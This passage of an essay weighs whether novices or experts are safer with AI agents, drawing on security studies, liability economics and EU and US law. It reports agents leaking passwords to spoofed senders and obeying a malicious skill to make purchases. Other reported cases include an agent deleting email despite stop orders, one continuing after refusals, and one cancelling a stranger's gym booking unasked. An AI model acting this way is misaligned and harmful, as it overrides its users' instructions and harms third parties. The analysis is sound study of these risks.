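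Pinchy looked up where the fake timesheet app would send the user and recognised the address as suspicious, which few novices would know how to do. But it sent passwords to "Dan" at an outside Gmail address, even though its instructions told it to verify the sender. It acknowledged the mistake when it later reviewed its actions. Varonis tried two models in the agent. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was less likely than Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to give sensitive information to outside sites without confirmation, but both complied with fraudulent requests that seemed to come from colleagues. Four emails are too few to estimate a success rate, and Varonis has a commercial interest in the results because it sells data security.

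No study in this area has given the same deceptive messages to agents and to novices, so we cannot say which would do better overall. The number of encounters matters as much as the success rate. In a hypothetical year, a novice who sees 20 deceptive messages and falls for 5 percent of them suffers one successful attack, while an agent that reads 2,000 hostile texts and falls for 0.1 percent suffers two. An agent can plausibly meet far more hostile text than its user, because it reads whole pages quickly and takes in text that a person would never see, such as white text on a white background. A novice who uses an agent can also still fall for the 20 messages they see themselves.

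Agents have one clear advantage over people, because their makers can improve all of them at once. When the stronger attacker had 150 tries, Gemini 3.6 Flash failed in 97 of 100 scenarios and Gemini 4 Argon failed in 13. No training course has improved the public's resistance that much. But copies of one model share its weaknesses, whereas people differ in what they fall for.

The agent and the user also have partly different weaknesses. Pinchy could inspect a web address but had no information about how Dan normally behaved, whereas most novices know who their colleagues and relatives are. Varonis suggests requiring a person's approval before an agent emails anyone for the first time. Ordinary software can enforce that rule whatever the model has read. The rule would have held back the message to "Dan", and the user would only have had to say whether they knew the address.

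## Whether inexperienced users are less safe than experts

The comparison with the 1990s assumes that security failures multiplied because novices arrived. Failures and novices did increase together, but there are at least three possible reasons. Novices may make worse choices than experts. They may choose just as well but outnumber experts, so that most victims are novices. Or products may require choices that even experts rarely make well.

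To find out whether novices are less safe than experts, researchers would have to compare novices and experts who use the same product for the same number of hours. If novices make worse choices, a larger share of them will come to harm. If both groups are harmed at the same rate, lack of expertise is not the problem, and the next step is to change the product. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 percent of each group suffers an attack every year, and that a new version cuts both rates to 1 percent by removing a decision users had to make. The old version was then too demanding for both groups. Several of these explanations can be true at once, but they call for different remedies, because training novices to behave like experts is little use if experts fail too.

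### Encrypting an email

*Why Johnny Can't Encrypt* (Whitten and Tygar, 1999) is the best-known study of novices and security software. It tested PGP 5.0, an email encryption program its makers advertised as accessible to novices. Each PGP user has a public key, which anyone may have, and a private key, which the user keeps secret. To send Alice a secret, you encrypt it with her public key, and only her private key can decrypt it.

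All twelve participants were experienced with email, but none could explain the difference between public-key and private-key encryption. Each played the coordinator of a political campaign and had 90 minutes to send a signed, encrypted message to five colleagues.

Only four participants succeeded. Three accidentally sent the secret unencrypted, and one of them seemed to believe that the program had encrypted it automatically. Seven encrypted the message with their own public key, so their colleagues could not read it. Another participant created a new key pair for each colleague and encrypted the message with those keys.

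The twelve participants were novices in cryptography, but all had been to college and some were programmers, so general skill with computers was not enough. Whitten and Tygar did not test any cryptographers, so the experiment can't show how much expertise would have helped. They blamed the program's design. People want to send an email, not manage keys, and they usually learn a program by trying things out. All three leaks happened while participants were experimenting like this, and nobody can take back a leaked secret.

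Sixteen years later, Ruoti, Andersen and colleagues (2015) asked pairs of people to exchange messages with Mailvelope, a newer PGP program that works inside webmail. Their paper, *Why Johnny Still, Still Can't Encrypt*, concluded that such tools were "still unusable for the masses." Yet in April 2016 WhatsApp finished turning on encryption for its billion or so users, who did not have to learn about keys or do anything else because the app managed the keys for them. Users still have to trust the company to supply the right keys unless they compare a code with each contact.

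### Fifty laptops in Montreal

A field study in Montreal compared people with more and less expertise. In *A Clinical Study of Risk Factors Related to Malware Infections*, Lalonde Lévesque, Nsiempba and colleagues (2013) sold 50 people identical Windows laptops at a discount, with antivirus software installed. For four months, the researchers recorded how people used the laptops and inspected each one monthly. The antivirus software caught 95 different threats on 19 laptops. On ten laptops, the inspections found unwanted programs that the software had missed. In all, 23 people encountered at least one threat.

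The researchers counted people as experts if they had set up a home network, created a web page and installed an operating system. The percentages in their fuller analysis, *Technological and Human Factors of Malware Attacks* (2018), give these numbers:

| | People | Encountered a threat | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 9 | 7 | 78% |
| Everyone else | 41 | 16 | 39% |

The experts' odds of encountering a threat were 5.47 times those of the others, but with only nine experts, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.007 to 29.7. If one of the seven experts who encountered a threat had avoided every threat, the result would no longer have been statistically significant. By another measure of expertise, people who worked in or studied computer science were slightly less likely than the rest to encounter a threat, though that difference was not significant.

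The results also count threats that the antivirus software blocked, so they measure exposure more than harm. People who encountered a threat had spent an average of 328 hours online, compared with 169 for those who did not, and had visited more than twice as many web pages. The experts may just have used their laptops more. The researchers also suggest that experts may be overconfident or more willing to take risks, but the odds are not adjusted for use, so they don't measure whether an expert was in more danger per hour.

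Earlier studies disagree too. According to the 2018 analysis, two found that software developers or technical staff encountered more malware, while a third found that security expertise was protective. Knowing how to install an operating system is a different skill from recognising a malicious download. The Montreal results are too weak to show that experts are less safe, but they don't support the idea that general computer skill protects people.

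### Owners who took charge

People who take an active interest in their computer's security do not necessarily have safer computers. *Do or Do Not, There Is No Try* (Forget, Pearman et al., 2016) compares data from people's home computers with what the owners said in interviews. The researchers observed 73 machines in the Pittsburgh area and interviewed 15 of the owners, whose median age was 63. Eight were "engaged", meaning they wanted to manage their computer's security themselves. The other seven ignored the subject or left it to a relative or a paid technician.

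Three machines had relatively secure settings, with security software running and up-to-date versions of the programs that attackers often exploit. All three belonged to disengaged owners, which would happen by chance about 8 percent of the time if engagement made no difference. The researchers also recorded other deficiencies, such as suspicious software, and the groups were nearly equal, with 2.5 per machine for engaged owners and 2.9 for disengaged ones.

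Some engaged owners had made their computers less safe. One, whom the researchers call John, read the descriptions of Windows updates and installed only those that seemed valuable, so he missed several important ones. Agnes had stopped using her antivirus software because she thought it was unnecessary. Disengaged owners mostly left automatic updates on because they had never touched the setting. But Betty relied on her husband to look after her computer, and although both thought it had security software, it had none and contained malicious programs.

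Forget and colleagues distinguish engagement from expertise, and some of the engaged owners knew very little. The people who did worst had often overestimated what they knew. A novice who follows online advice about an agent's settings could make the same mistake.

### What experts do differently

Security specialists have different habits from other people. In *no one can hack my mind*, Ion, Reeder and Consolvo (2015) surveyed 231 people with at least five years' experience in computer security and 294 non-experts. They asked both groups for the most important things they did to stay safe online. Experts most often named installing updates, using a password manager and using two-factor authentication, which requires something besides a password to log in. Non-experts most often named using antivirus software, visiting only known websites and changing passwords frequently.

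Non-experts were therefore making an effort, but much of it went into measures that experts considered less useful. Experts told others not to open emails or click on links from unknown people, but were more likely than non-experts to say they did these things themselves. They may have had better protection if something went wrong, or they may have been overconfident. The survey recorded what people said they did, not who suffered attacks.

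These differences have lasted. Busse, Schäfer and Smith's *Replication* repeated the survey about four years later with 288 non-experts and 75 mostly European experts. It found only minor changes in experts' advice and non-experts' behaviour, according to a second *Replication* by Ortloff, Tang and colleagues (2025), a further update ten years after the original.

### Whether users are to blame

Anne Adams and Angela Sasse argued in *Users Are Not the Enemy* (1999) that people should not be blamed for such failures. They studied employees who had to remember several passwords and change them often. Many wrote their passwords down or chose easily guessed ones. Adams and Sasse found that the rules made it hard to work and that nobody had explained the threats to staff, though security departments saw the behavior as carelessness. Stricter rules would have given employees more reason to get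 around them. Ion and colleagues list the study among the first to show that people often work around security requirements.

In a 2009 paper subtitled *The Rational Rejection of Security Advice by Users*, Cormac Herley argued that following security advice can take users more time than it saves. Suppose an attack affects 1 percent of users a year and each victim spends ten hours clearing up. Averaged over all users, the loss is six minutes a year, or about one second a day. Advice that takes each user more than a second a day to follow therefore takes more time than the attack does, even if it prevents every case.

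Herley valued an hour of all American internet users' time at about $2.5 billion. Spending one minute a day checking web addresses for signs of phishing would take each user about six hours a year, at a total cost of about $15 billion. Herley estimated that this was around a hundred times users' total losses to phishing. People who ignored advice to check addresses were therefore not necessarily being foolish, even if they might not have understood the calculation.

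The calculation works best for common, moderate losses that are spread fairly evenly. It works less well when a few victims lose their savings, because many people would give up a minute a day to avoid a small chance of that. The result could also differ for an agent that can spend money and read all of its user's mail, since one successful attack could harm the victim much more than losing ten hours would.

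Some protective habits also take almost no effort. Leaving automatic updates on takes no time apart from the occasional restart, and installing Microsoft's fix promptly was enough to keep Blaster out. Forget and colleagues describe an earlier study of 37 Windows users in which 12 had machines that were more secure than they intended, partly because some had tried to turn off automatic updates but lacked the skill to do it.

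The Montreal study found no link between outdated programs and threats. Laptops had about seven outdated programs on average, whether or not they had encountered a threat. But most of the threats were trojans, harmful programs disguised as useful ones, and updates do little to stop people from installing those. The sample was also too small to rule out a moderate effect. Updates are still worth installing because they protect against known flaws in software.

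### How professionals supervise agents

Most of the evidence on experts who use agents comes from programmers. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, about 70 percent of whom had worked in IT for more than five years. Of those surveyed, 107 answered questions about permissions and could choose more than one answer.

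| How they handle an agent's requests | Share |
|---|---|
| Check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
| Read requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim requests | 33.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |

Fewer than half of the respondents said they read requests carefully, and these self-reports probably flatter them. One interviewee found reading every request exhausting, and another said that stopping to click every ten seconds defeated the purpose of a faster tool. A third interviewee, with three hours to deliver some work, would read nothing and only test the result. These professionals understood the commands better than a novice would, but time pressure and repetition made them less attentive too. That fits Anthropic's experiment, in which professional testers approved most of the dangerous commands.

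Experienced users also lacked a clear view of what their agents were doing. In the survey, 73 percent said they fully understood their agents' behaviour, but 62.6 percent had doubts about whether agents really did what they claimed. After one interviewee refused several requests from Codex, it stopped asking and continued another way, and the interviewee could not tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. Another interviewee had given an agent access to a whole workspace to change one project, and the agent changed others as well.

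The respondents were much firmer about what an agent could have access to at all. About 62 percent would never give it sensitive data, 59 percent email or other personal information, and 56 percent full administrative control of a computer. An assistant that pays the electricity bill needs the email access that most of these professionals would refuse. Programmers lose little by refusing, because a coding agent rarely needs to read personal email. The survey does not show what the same people would allow if they wanted an agent to run their errands.

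Salerno and colleagues studied no novices and did not collect enough information to compare junior and senior staff. Their results show that professionals struggle with approval prompts, but not whether they struggle less than other people.

### Summer Yue's inbox

Summer Yue, the AI safety director at Meta, should be better prepared than almost anyone to supervise an agent. But Yue's OpenClaw agent deleted email in bulk despite an instruction to confirm first, and it kept going after Yue sent messages from a phone ordering it to stop. According to Krebs on Security, Yue said the only way to stop it was to run to the Mac Mini "like I was defusing a bomb."

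Yue had asked for a sensible precaution, but an expert's typed instruction is no more binding on an agent than anyone else's. The incident therefore seems to have had more to do with how much the product requires of its users than with any lack of knowledge on Yue's part. A single case can't show how often experts have such accidents, and this one became famous because of Yue's job, while a retiree who lost an inbox in the same way might never make the news.

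Yue's experience did help after the agent went wrong. Yue recognised what was happening and knew which machine was running the agent and how to stop it there. Someone who had paid an engineer to install OpenClaw on a rented server might not have known where to go to stop it.

### Limiting the damage

Experts' main advantage may be that they limit what they can lose when an agent makes a mistake, so they need to pay less attention to what it does. An agent in James Wilson's isolated virtual machine could reach only what Wilson had put there. Several of the professionals whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed paid less attention to prompts when the agent worked in a sandbox, and 82 percent of the survey respondents were more willing to grant permissions in an isolated environment. One interviewee relied on backups and on Git, which records successive versions of files so that programmers can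 restore an earlier one.

Suppose a novice and an expert each have a 5 percent chance a year that an agent will delete an important folder (all figures are invented). The novice has no backup and would need 40 hours to redo the work, so the expected loss is two hours a year. The expert can restore the folder in one hour, so the expected loss is three minutes. If the expert uses agents five times as much and the risk rises to 25 percent, the expected loss is 15 minutes. Experts could therefore have more accidents than novices, just as they encountered more threats in Montreal, and still suffer less harm.

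Backups do not help with a leaked password or a payment to a thief. Experts still have an advantage in these cases because they are more likely to check the agent's logs, work out which accounts it could reach, and cancel the passwords and keys for those accounts. But they need to act quickly, and an expert who does not notice the theft has no advantage.

*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 30 specialists and lists what a person needs to oversee an agent: the power to intervene, enough information to understand the situation, the authority to act, and a procedure for when something goes wrong. Novices who run an agent on their own laptop have the authority but often lack the rest. The paper calls for public guidance suited to different groups, including older adults and people with limited digital skills. Guidance could help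 a novice set up a backup, but it would help less with building a virtual machine, which a vendor could provide for everyone.

No published study appears to have compared novices and experts using the same agent for the same tasks. Jenkins and colleagues wrote in 2026 that researchers had not yet systematically examined agents from the point of view of users' security and privacy. Yan tested only people outside the software industry, while Salerno and colleagues questioned only people inside it. The two studies also covered different tasks and used different measures, so comparing their percentages would not show the effect of expertise. A direct comparison would have to follow both groups for months as they used an agent with their own files and accounts, and record what each person lost and recovered, because a study that counted only approvals would miss experts' clearest advantage.

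## Who pays for the damage

Experts can often restore a deleted folder themselves, but a novice who loses files or money may need someone else to recover or pay for what was lost. Whoever has to pay for an accident has a reason to prevent the next one. An externality is a cost that falls on someone other than the person or firm whose choice causes it. If a company's software harms people and the company doesn't pay for the harm, that harm is an externality, and the company has less reason to spend money preventing it.

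### Cash machines in Britain and the United States

When a customer denied making a cash machine withdrawal that appeared in the bank's records, American banks had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying, but in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Ross Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) argued that who bore the burden of proof determined how well banks protected their machines. American banks suffered much less fraud than banks in the other three countries, where the banks grew careless and changed only after epidemics of fraud.

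British customers also had to argue against officials who trusted the machines. Before a group of customers sued, the minister responsible for banking said that only one transaction in 1.5 million went wrong. Under pressure from the customers' lawyers, that figure rose in stages to one in 34,000, which would mean about 30,000 wrong withdrawals a year. A single customer disputing a withdrawal could not have forced this revision.

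American banks had less fraud than European banks even though they spent less on security. Anderson's explanation is that they spent the money more effectively because they would have to pay for their mistakes. But four countries are a small sample, and they differed in other ways too.

### Why insecure products sold well

Let F be what it costs a vendor to prevent some kind of harm, L the total loss to everyone if the vendor does nothing, and b the share of that loss that the vendor bears through refunds, fines and lost customers. Prevention is worthwhile for society if F < L. It is worthwhile for the vendor only if

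F < b × L.

Suppose a fix costs $1 million and would prevent losses of $10 million. A vendor that bears 5 percent of the losses would save only $500,000, so it has no financial reason to make the fix. A vendor that bears 20 percent would save $2 million and would go ahead. American banks bore a high share of losses, and British banks bore a low share.

Software vendors might still have a high b if customers avoided insecure products, but customers usually can't tell which ones are insecure. Anderson borrows an example from the economist George Akerlof. A town has 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers would pay the average, $2,000, but nobody sells a good car for that. Once buyers notice that only bad cars are for sale, the price falls to $1,000. A careful software company has the same problem, because it must charge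 more for protection that customers can't see. A novice can find out in a day whether an agent books taxis correctly, but not how it will respond to a hostile email six months later.

Independent testing could help, but the result may depend on who pays for it. Anderson compares two schemes for evaluating secure products. Under the American "Orange Book", the government tested products it intended to rely on. Under the later Common Criteria, the vendor chose and paid a commercial laboratory, so the vendor had a reason to look for the most lenient one. Anthropic likewise commissioned the Trajectory Labs tests in which its own models did best. Those results may still be accurate, but a buyer has to trust that Anthropic would have published worse ones.

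Early market share also mattered more than security. People chose Windows partly because it had the most programs, and developers wrote for Windows because it had the most users. A company that fell behind in such a market might never catch up. Anderson therefore considered the attitude "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" perfectly rational. Vendors also had to attract developers by making their work easy, and compulsory security would have made it harder. Users instead spent their own time on problems that neither the vendor nor the developers had to deal with.

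OpenClaw has grown in a similar way, since more users attract more people to write skills. But its underlying language model is easier to replace than Windows was. An OpenClaw user can switch to another company's model without losing the skills, so model companies cannot count on keeping dissatisfied customers. These companies still benefit from releasing early, though, and customers can only punish a failure after they notice it.

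Even a well-informed customer has little reason to pay for other people's safety. In early 2000, attackers used hijacked computers to flood several well-known websites with traffic. The economist Hal Varian remarked that people might spend $100 on antivirus software to protect themselves but would hardly spend $1 to keep their machines from attacking Amazon. The owners of the cameras in the Mirai botnet likewise had little reason to pay to stop their cameras from attacking others. Varian proposed charging the network operators whose networks carried the traffic from its source, because these operators could press their customers to install protection or supply it themselves.

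Misplaced incentives of this kind are common. *Economics of Information Security* (Anderson and Schneier, 2005) adds the example of hospital record systems. Administrators specified these systems, so they had thorough billing features but protected patients' privacy less well.

### The licence and the $1.95 million mistake

Software companies also kept b low by contract. A typical licence limited the company's liability to the price of the program, and customers accepted the licence by opening the package or using the software. The Supreme Court of Washington considered such a licence in *MA Mortenson Co. v. Timberline Software Corporation* (2000).

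In July 1993, Mortenson, a construction company, ordered eight copies of a program for preparing bids. That December it used the program to bid for work at a Seattle hospital. The program displayed the error message "Abort: Cannot find alternate" 19 times that day, but Mortenson submitted the bid anyway. It won the contract, then found that its bid was about $1.95 million too low. An internal memo later showed that Timberline, the program's maker, had known of a bug since May, before Mortenson ordered the program. Timberline had sent some other customers a newer version.

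Timberline's licence capped its liability at the licence fee. Mortenson said its staff had never seen the licence, which was printed on the disk pouches and inside the manuals. The court ruled that using the program counted as agreement, whether or not Mortenson's staff had read the licence. It found the cap fair, since nobody had hidden the terms and Mortenson was an experienced commercial buyer. Justice Sanders dissented, arguing that the two companies made their contract when Timberline's dealer signed the purchase order, so the licence was only a proposal to change it.

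A household might have had a stronger argument that the terms were unfair than a national construction company did, but it might still have lost. The court in the construction company's case relied partly on a case about a family that had bought a computer by telephone, in which another court held that competent adults are bound by such terms, "read or unread". In a third case, however, a court rejected a clause that required consumers to pay $4,000 in advance to have a dispute heard. FindLaw's *Protecting Consequential Damages Waivers In Software License Agreements* describes the law on such limits as unsettled, with courts applying the same commercial code and reaching different results. Few families would hire a lawyer to find out how a court would rule in their case.

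### Why Microsoft changed course in 2002

On 15 January 2002 Bill Gates, then Microsoft's chairman, sent employees a memo titled "Trustworthy Computing". He told them to choose security whenever they had to choose between adding a feature and fixing a security problem. Microsoft then paused Windows development for about two months while some 8,500 people took security training and searched the code for flaws. Gates later said the work cost more than $100 million.

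Pressure from business customers is a better explanation for this than fear of lawsuits, because licences like Timberline's protected Microsoft well. In 2001 the Code Red and Nimda worms attacked Microsoft's web-server software. That September the research firm Gartner advised companies hit by both to start looking for alternatives immediately. One was Apache, a free program that already ran more websites than Microsoft's. Companies could move their websites to another program more easily than households could leave Windows.

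Microsoft also had new products to protect. It wanted people to store personal information with its internet services, and Gates warned in the memo that customers who could not trust the company would not use its other work. One service, Passport, let people log in to many websites with one account and stored their credit card details. Privacy groups complained about it to the US Federal Trade Commission in July 2001. In August 2002 Microsoft settled the agency's charges that it had exaggerated Passport's security, and agreed to outside audits every two years for 20 years.

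The settlement came after the memo, so regulation was probably a smaller influence than customers, although Microsoft knew about the complaint. Gates also mentioned the terrorist attacks of September 2001, which had made security a more prominent concern. One company and one memo aren't enough to separate these causes, but they show that b can rise without any liability if valuable customers can leave.

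This pressure was slow to benefit households. Microsoft turned on the Windows XP firewall by default two and a half years after the memo and nine years after Windows 95 went on sale. Companies that buy agents for their staff could demand safer designs too, and novices would benefit if they used the same product. But vendors may instead give business customers separate administrator controls, which would not protect a retiree with a personal subscription.

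### Arguments over liability

Making vendors pay for the harm their products cause would raise b directly, including for harm to customers who cannot leave. The vendor also knows the product best, can fix a flaw for everyone, and can spread the cost across all its customers. If one user in 1,000 loses an average of $500 a year because of an agent, full compensation would add 50 cents a year to each subscription. Most people would probably accept that to avoid a small chance of losing $500.

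The calculation is less favourable if the losses come all at once. Suppose one attack costs ten million users $200 each on the same day. The vendor would owe $2 billion, which many companies could not pay. Insurers are also wary of risks that can hit every customer at once. Agents that share one model carry this risk, so the objection about cost is stronger for a rare disaster than for ordinary accidents.

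Full compensation could also make users careless. Windows users would have had even less reason to install the fix for Blaster if Microsoft had owed them for the damage. The usual answer is to reduce compensation for people who contributed to their own loss. That works if they skipped a precaution they could reasonably have been expected to take, but novices could get nothing if courts treated every mistaken click as their fault.

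Liability would probably slow releases. Some delay is intended, since it gives a company time to find flaws before the public does. But delay also makes people wait for useful products, and a company that fears lawsuits may test every update for longer, including the ones that fix security flaws. The effect on those fixes depends on whether the law punishes late fixes as well as faulty ones.

Free software is the hardest case. A volunteer who gives a program away has no income from it to pay damages and might stop publishing if anyone could sue. Exempting volunteers protects much useful work but leaves anyone harmed by a free agent with nobody to sue. One compromise is to exempt volunteers but hold companies liable when they package volunteers' work for customers, as Tencent did with QClaw.

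### Europe's new liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, adopts this compromise. It counts software as a product and makes the manufacturer compensate people harmed by a defect, even if the manufacturer was not careless. Free and open-source software is exempt if it is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that gives its agent away to attract business is not exempt. The explanatory recitals, in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*, treat software the same whether it runs on the user's device or in the cloud.

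The directive applies to products first placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. A correction published in May 2026 changed the date from 9 December. Agents launched by 8 December may remain under the old rules, and courts will have to decide when an update changes an agent enough to count as a new product.

Member states also have to write the directive into national law by 9 December, and victims normally can't use it against a company until their state has done so. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted only three that had finished by about August: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Twelve others had drafts, and those of Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands were the furthest along.

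Anderson's cash-machine customers would have welcomed the rules on evidence. The victim still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. But if the victim presents a plausible case, the company has to disclose relevant evidence, and the court presumes a defect if the company refuses. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult for the victim to prove and the victim shows that they are likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions. Agents are harder for an outsider to explain than most products, so this rule could help novices a great deal.

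If an agent is defective because it obeys instructions in emails, its manufacturer is no less liable because a stranger sent the email. The manufacturer could argue that nobody knew enough to discover the defect when the product came out, but prompt injection is too well known for that to be a promising defence. The manufacturer is also liable for failing to supply updates that the product needs to stay safe, as long as it controls those updates. It cannot exclude any of this liability in a contract, so a clause like Timberline's would not protect it.

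The user's own fault can reduce or eliminate compensation, so a vendor may present a click on "Allow" as evidence that the user accepted the risk. The court would also have to consider how the vendor could have expected people to use the product and what its intended users need. A vendor whose own figures show that users approve nearly every request would find it harder to argue that it expected them to read each one.

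The directive's main weakness for agents is that it covers only some losses. It covers death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, as well as damage to property and the destruction of data that people do not use for work. It does not cover a loss of privacy or stolen money by itself, so a victim whose agent emptied a bank account would have to claim under another law. The directive could cover private email that an agent deleted, but not the client reports that QClaw erased from Luo's computer, because Luo used them for work.

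### Security requirements before a sale

The Product Liability Directive applies after something has gone wrong, while the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), the Cyber Resilience Act, sets requirements that products must meet beforehand. From 11 December 2027, when most of the Act applies, products will need a secure default configuration and, where appropriate, automatic security updates that users can turn off. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning to the authorities within 24 hours.

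The regulation covers an agent that people install on a computer, along with any remote service that its maker designed to make it work. It is less clear whether it covers an agent that people use only through a website. Non-commercial free software is exempt here too, and foundations that support free software for commercial use have lighter duties and face no fines. Other manufacturers can face fines of up to €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. None of that money goes to people who lost files, but under the Product Liability Directive, a court presumes that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage the victim suffered. From December 2027, an unsafe default could therefore make it much easier for a victim to win compensation.

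Britain has taken a narrower approach, aimed at the default passwords that Mirai exploited. Since 29 April 2024, makers of internet-connected consumer devices have had to give each device a unique password or let the owner set one. They must also publish a contact for reporting flaws and state how long they will supply security updates. Fines can reach £10 million or 4 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. The law would cover a smart speaker with a built-in agent, but not an agent that someone downloads to a laptop.

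### Payments and autonomy in American law

The United States has no equivalent of the European directive for software, but it has strong rules on payments. Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, a customer who loses a card or code owes at most $50 for unauthorised transfers if they tell the bank within two business days of discovering the loss. After that the limit is $500. If the customer does not report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days of receiving the statement that shows it, there may be no limit on what they owe for later ones. The bank has to prove that a disputed transfer was authorised. A separate law limits a customer's liability for unauthorised credit card use to $50 and also puts the burden of proof on the card company.

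Both laws depend on whether somebody else made the payment without the customer's authority. A thief with a stolen card number clearly did. Neither law mentions agents, and their purchases are less clear because the customer gave the agent the card and the agent is not a person. If the agent misunderstands a request and buys the wrong flight, the bank can argue that the customer authorised it to shop. If a hostile web page makes the agent buy a gift card for a stranger, the customer has a better case, since the stranger started the payment and received the benefit. A record that the customer approved the purchase would make either case harder for the customer to win.

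Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, people or companies that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend themselves in court by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they could not have foreseen the harm or that someone else was partly to blame, so the law does not create an automatic right to compensation. It has no exemption for free software.

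| Law | Agent supplied by a company | Non-commercial open-source agent | User who approved the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive | Maker liable for defects, for some kinds of loss | Exempt | May receive less or nothing |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Must meet security rules if people install it | Exempt | Approval does not excuse a breach |
| British password rules | Apply only to connected devices | Apply only to connected devices | Approval makes no difference |
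| US payment rules | Bank bears most unauthorised payments | Same | Payment may count as authorised |
| California's AB 316 | Maker cannot blame the AI's autonomy | Same | May share the blame |

### What users agree to

Agent providers use contracts much like Timberline's. The table compares OpenAI's terms for individual ChatGPT users and Anthropic's for Claude, both as of the end of 2025, with the licence for OpenClaw. The last column assumes that the user has paid $20 a month for at least a year.

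| Agent | What the user answers for | Limit on the provider's liability | Limit at $20 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | What they enter, and checking what comes back | Fees for 12 months or $100, whichever is greater | $240 |
| Claude | What they enter, and the actions Claude takes | Fees for six months or $100, whichever is greater | $120 |
| OpenClaw | Everything | No liability at all | $0 |

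Anthropic's terms address agents most directly. They define "actions" as what the service does on the user's behalf and make the user responsible for them. This resembles the rule for British cash machines, because the company that designed the agent makes people who cannot inspect it responsible for its mistakes. OpenClaw's licence, a standard one for free software, goes further and excludes all liability, but its developers charge nothing.

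These limits apply only as far as the law allows. They could not reduce what a European user is owed under the Product Liability Directive, and an American bank's duties to its customers do not depend on a contract with OpenAI. A company can also pay more than its terms require. Still, someone who reads the terms after an accident may conclude that there is no point in complaining.

### Jason Weitzman's refund

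Jason Weitzman, of Martinez, California, used Claude to build software for a technology company. ABC7 San Francisco's *Martinez man says his AI was hacked as fraudulent charges racked up* (2026) reports that Chase Bank emailed him in June 2026 about several gift purchases in euros that he had not authorised. Two of them, totalling about $315, had gone through, and more charges followed over the next two days.

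Weitzman, a former information security director, looked through the software installed with Claude and said that a skill had instructed Claude to buy gift accounts using the digital wallet stored on the computer. Anthropic told the reporters that the charges seemed to come from "a compromise of the user's device, not the Claude app itself." Both explanations could describe the same event, since installing a harmful skill is one way to compromise a computer, but they differ over whose failure it was. Neither side has published the skill or a log of Claude's actions, so an outsider cannot tell whether Claude followed hostile instructions or other malware made the purchases without it.

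Weitzman contacted Anthropic about two dozen times. Anthropic had banned the account, which shut Weitzman out of its live support, and an appeal failed. Chase refused the claim, citing a receipt from Claude as proof that Weitzman had authorised the charges. It also told the reporters that the purchase came from Weitzman's known IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. Chase said it had asked for evidence of hacking and Weitzman had declined to provide more documents, but Weitzman said the bank never asked.

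Neither the receipt nor the IP address can show who made the purchase. The receipt shows only that someone bought something. The IP address would help to rule out a thief using a stolen password from another country. But if a skill made Claude buy the gifts on Weitzman's own computer, the purchase would come from the same address as one Weitzman made deliberately. Banks have used such signs to recognise their customers for years, and an agent on the customer's machine will usually produce the same ones.

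American law puts the burden of proof on the bank, but that helps most if the customer can take the bank to court, and few people would sue over $315. Weitzman instead called the station's consumer reporters. Anthropic then refunded the money and restored the account, and said it had also taken extra steps to protect users' payment information. The rule that Anderson credits with making American banks careful gave Weitzman little practical help because the bank decided the dispute itself.

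A novice would probably have done worse than Weitzman, who knew how to search the computer for a cause. Weitzman was also lucky in where the gifts were bought. The receipt came from Claude, so Anthropic seems to have received the money and was able to return it. If the gifts had come from an unrelated shop, Anthropic could have blamed the device and the shop could have said the payment was valid. The refund also exceeded both liability limits in the table. We cannot infer from one case how companies treat most victims, especially as this one became public because the usual channels had failed.

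### The gym's waiting list

In August 2026 ABC News in Australia reported a case in which a user gained from a stranger's loss. A man identified only as Andrew had asked an OpenClaw agent to book morning gym classes. The agent found a way around the gym's limits and reserved places months ahead. Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether the agent could move him up. According to Information Age, the agent replied that it had "tested this with the person in waitlist position #1 – and it actually went through." It had removed that person from the list, which moved Andrew up to third. Andrew told the agent to reverse the change, but it could not.

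The gym's booking software did not check that the person cancelling a place was the one who held it. Security Affairs' *Gym Booking Task Turns Into Real-World AI Cyberattack* describes how Andrew later had the agent draft an email to warn the supplier, checked it and had the agent send it. Some readers doubted the story because Andrew works for a company that sells AI products. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, said that any harness could have done the same, but that the latest models from the leading companies usually refuse to do such things. Andrew reportedly used one of Anthropic's Claude models, though it is not known which.

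In ASD (2026), Australia's cyber security agency pointed out that Andrew had not explicitly approved the removal. It recommended that people use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and review what they do, particularly when other people could be affected. But booking a gym class is already a very low-risk task. The agent also carried out the removal before describing it as a test, so Andrew had no chance to refuse. An approval prompt would have helped only if it had made clear that someone else would lose a place.

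Hayden Delaney, a technology lawyer, told ABC News that software cannot be liable because it is not a legal person. The responsible party might be the agent's designer, the model's developer, the booking system's operator or Andrew himself, and Delaney called the question an "unknown area of liability in Australia." The laws described above would do little for the displaced gym-goer. Losing a place on a waiting list is neither property damage nor loss of data under the European directive. In California, Andrew and the developers could not have blamed the agent's autonomy, but the gym-goer would still have had to prove a loss worth suing over.

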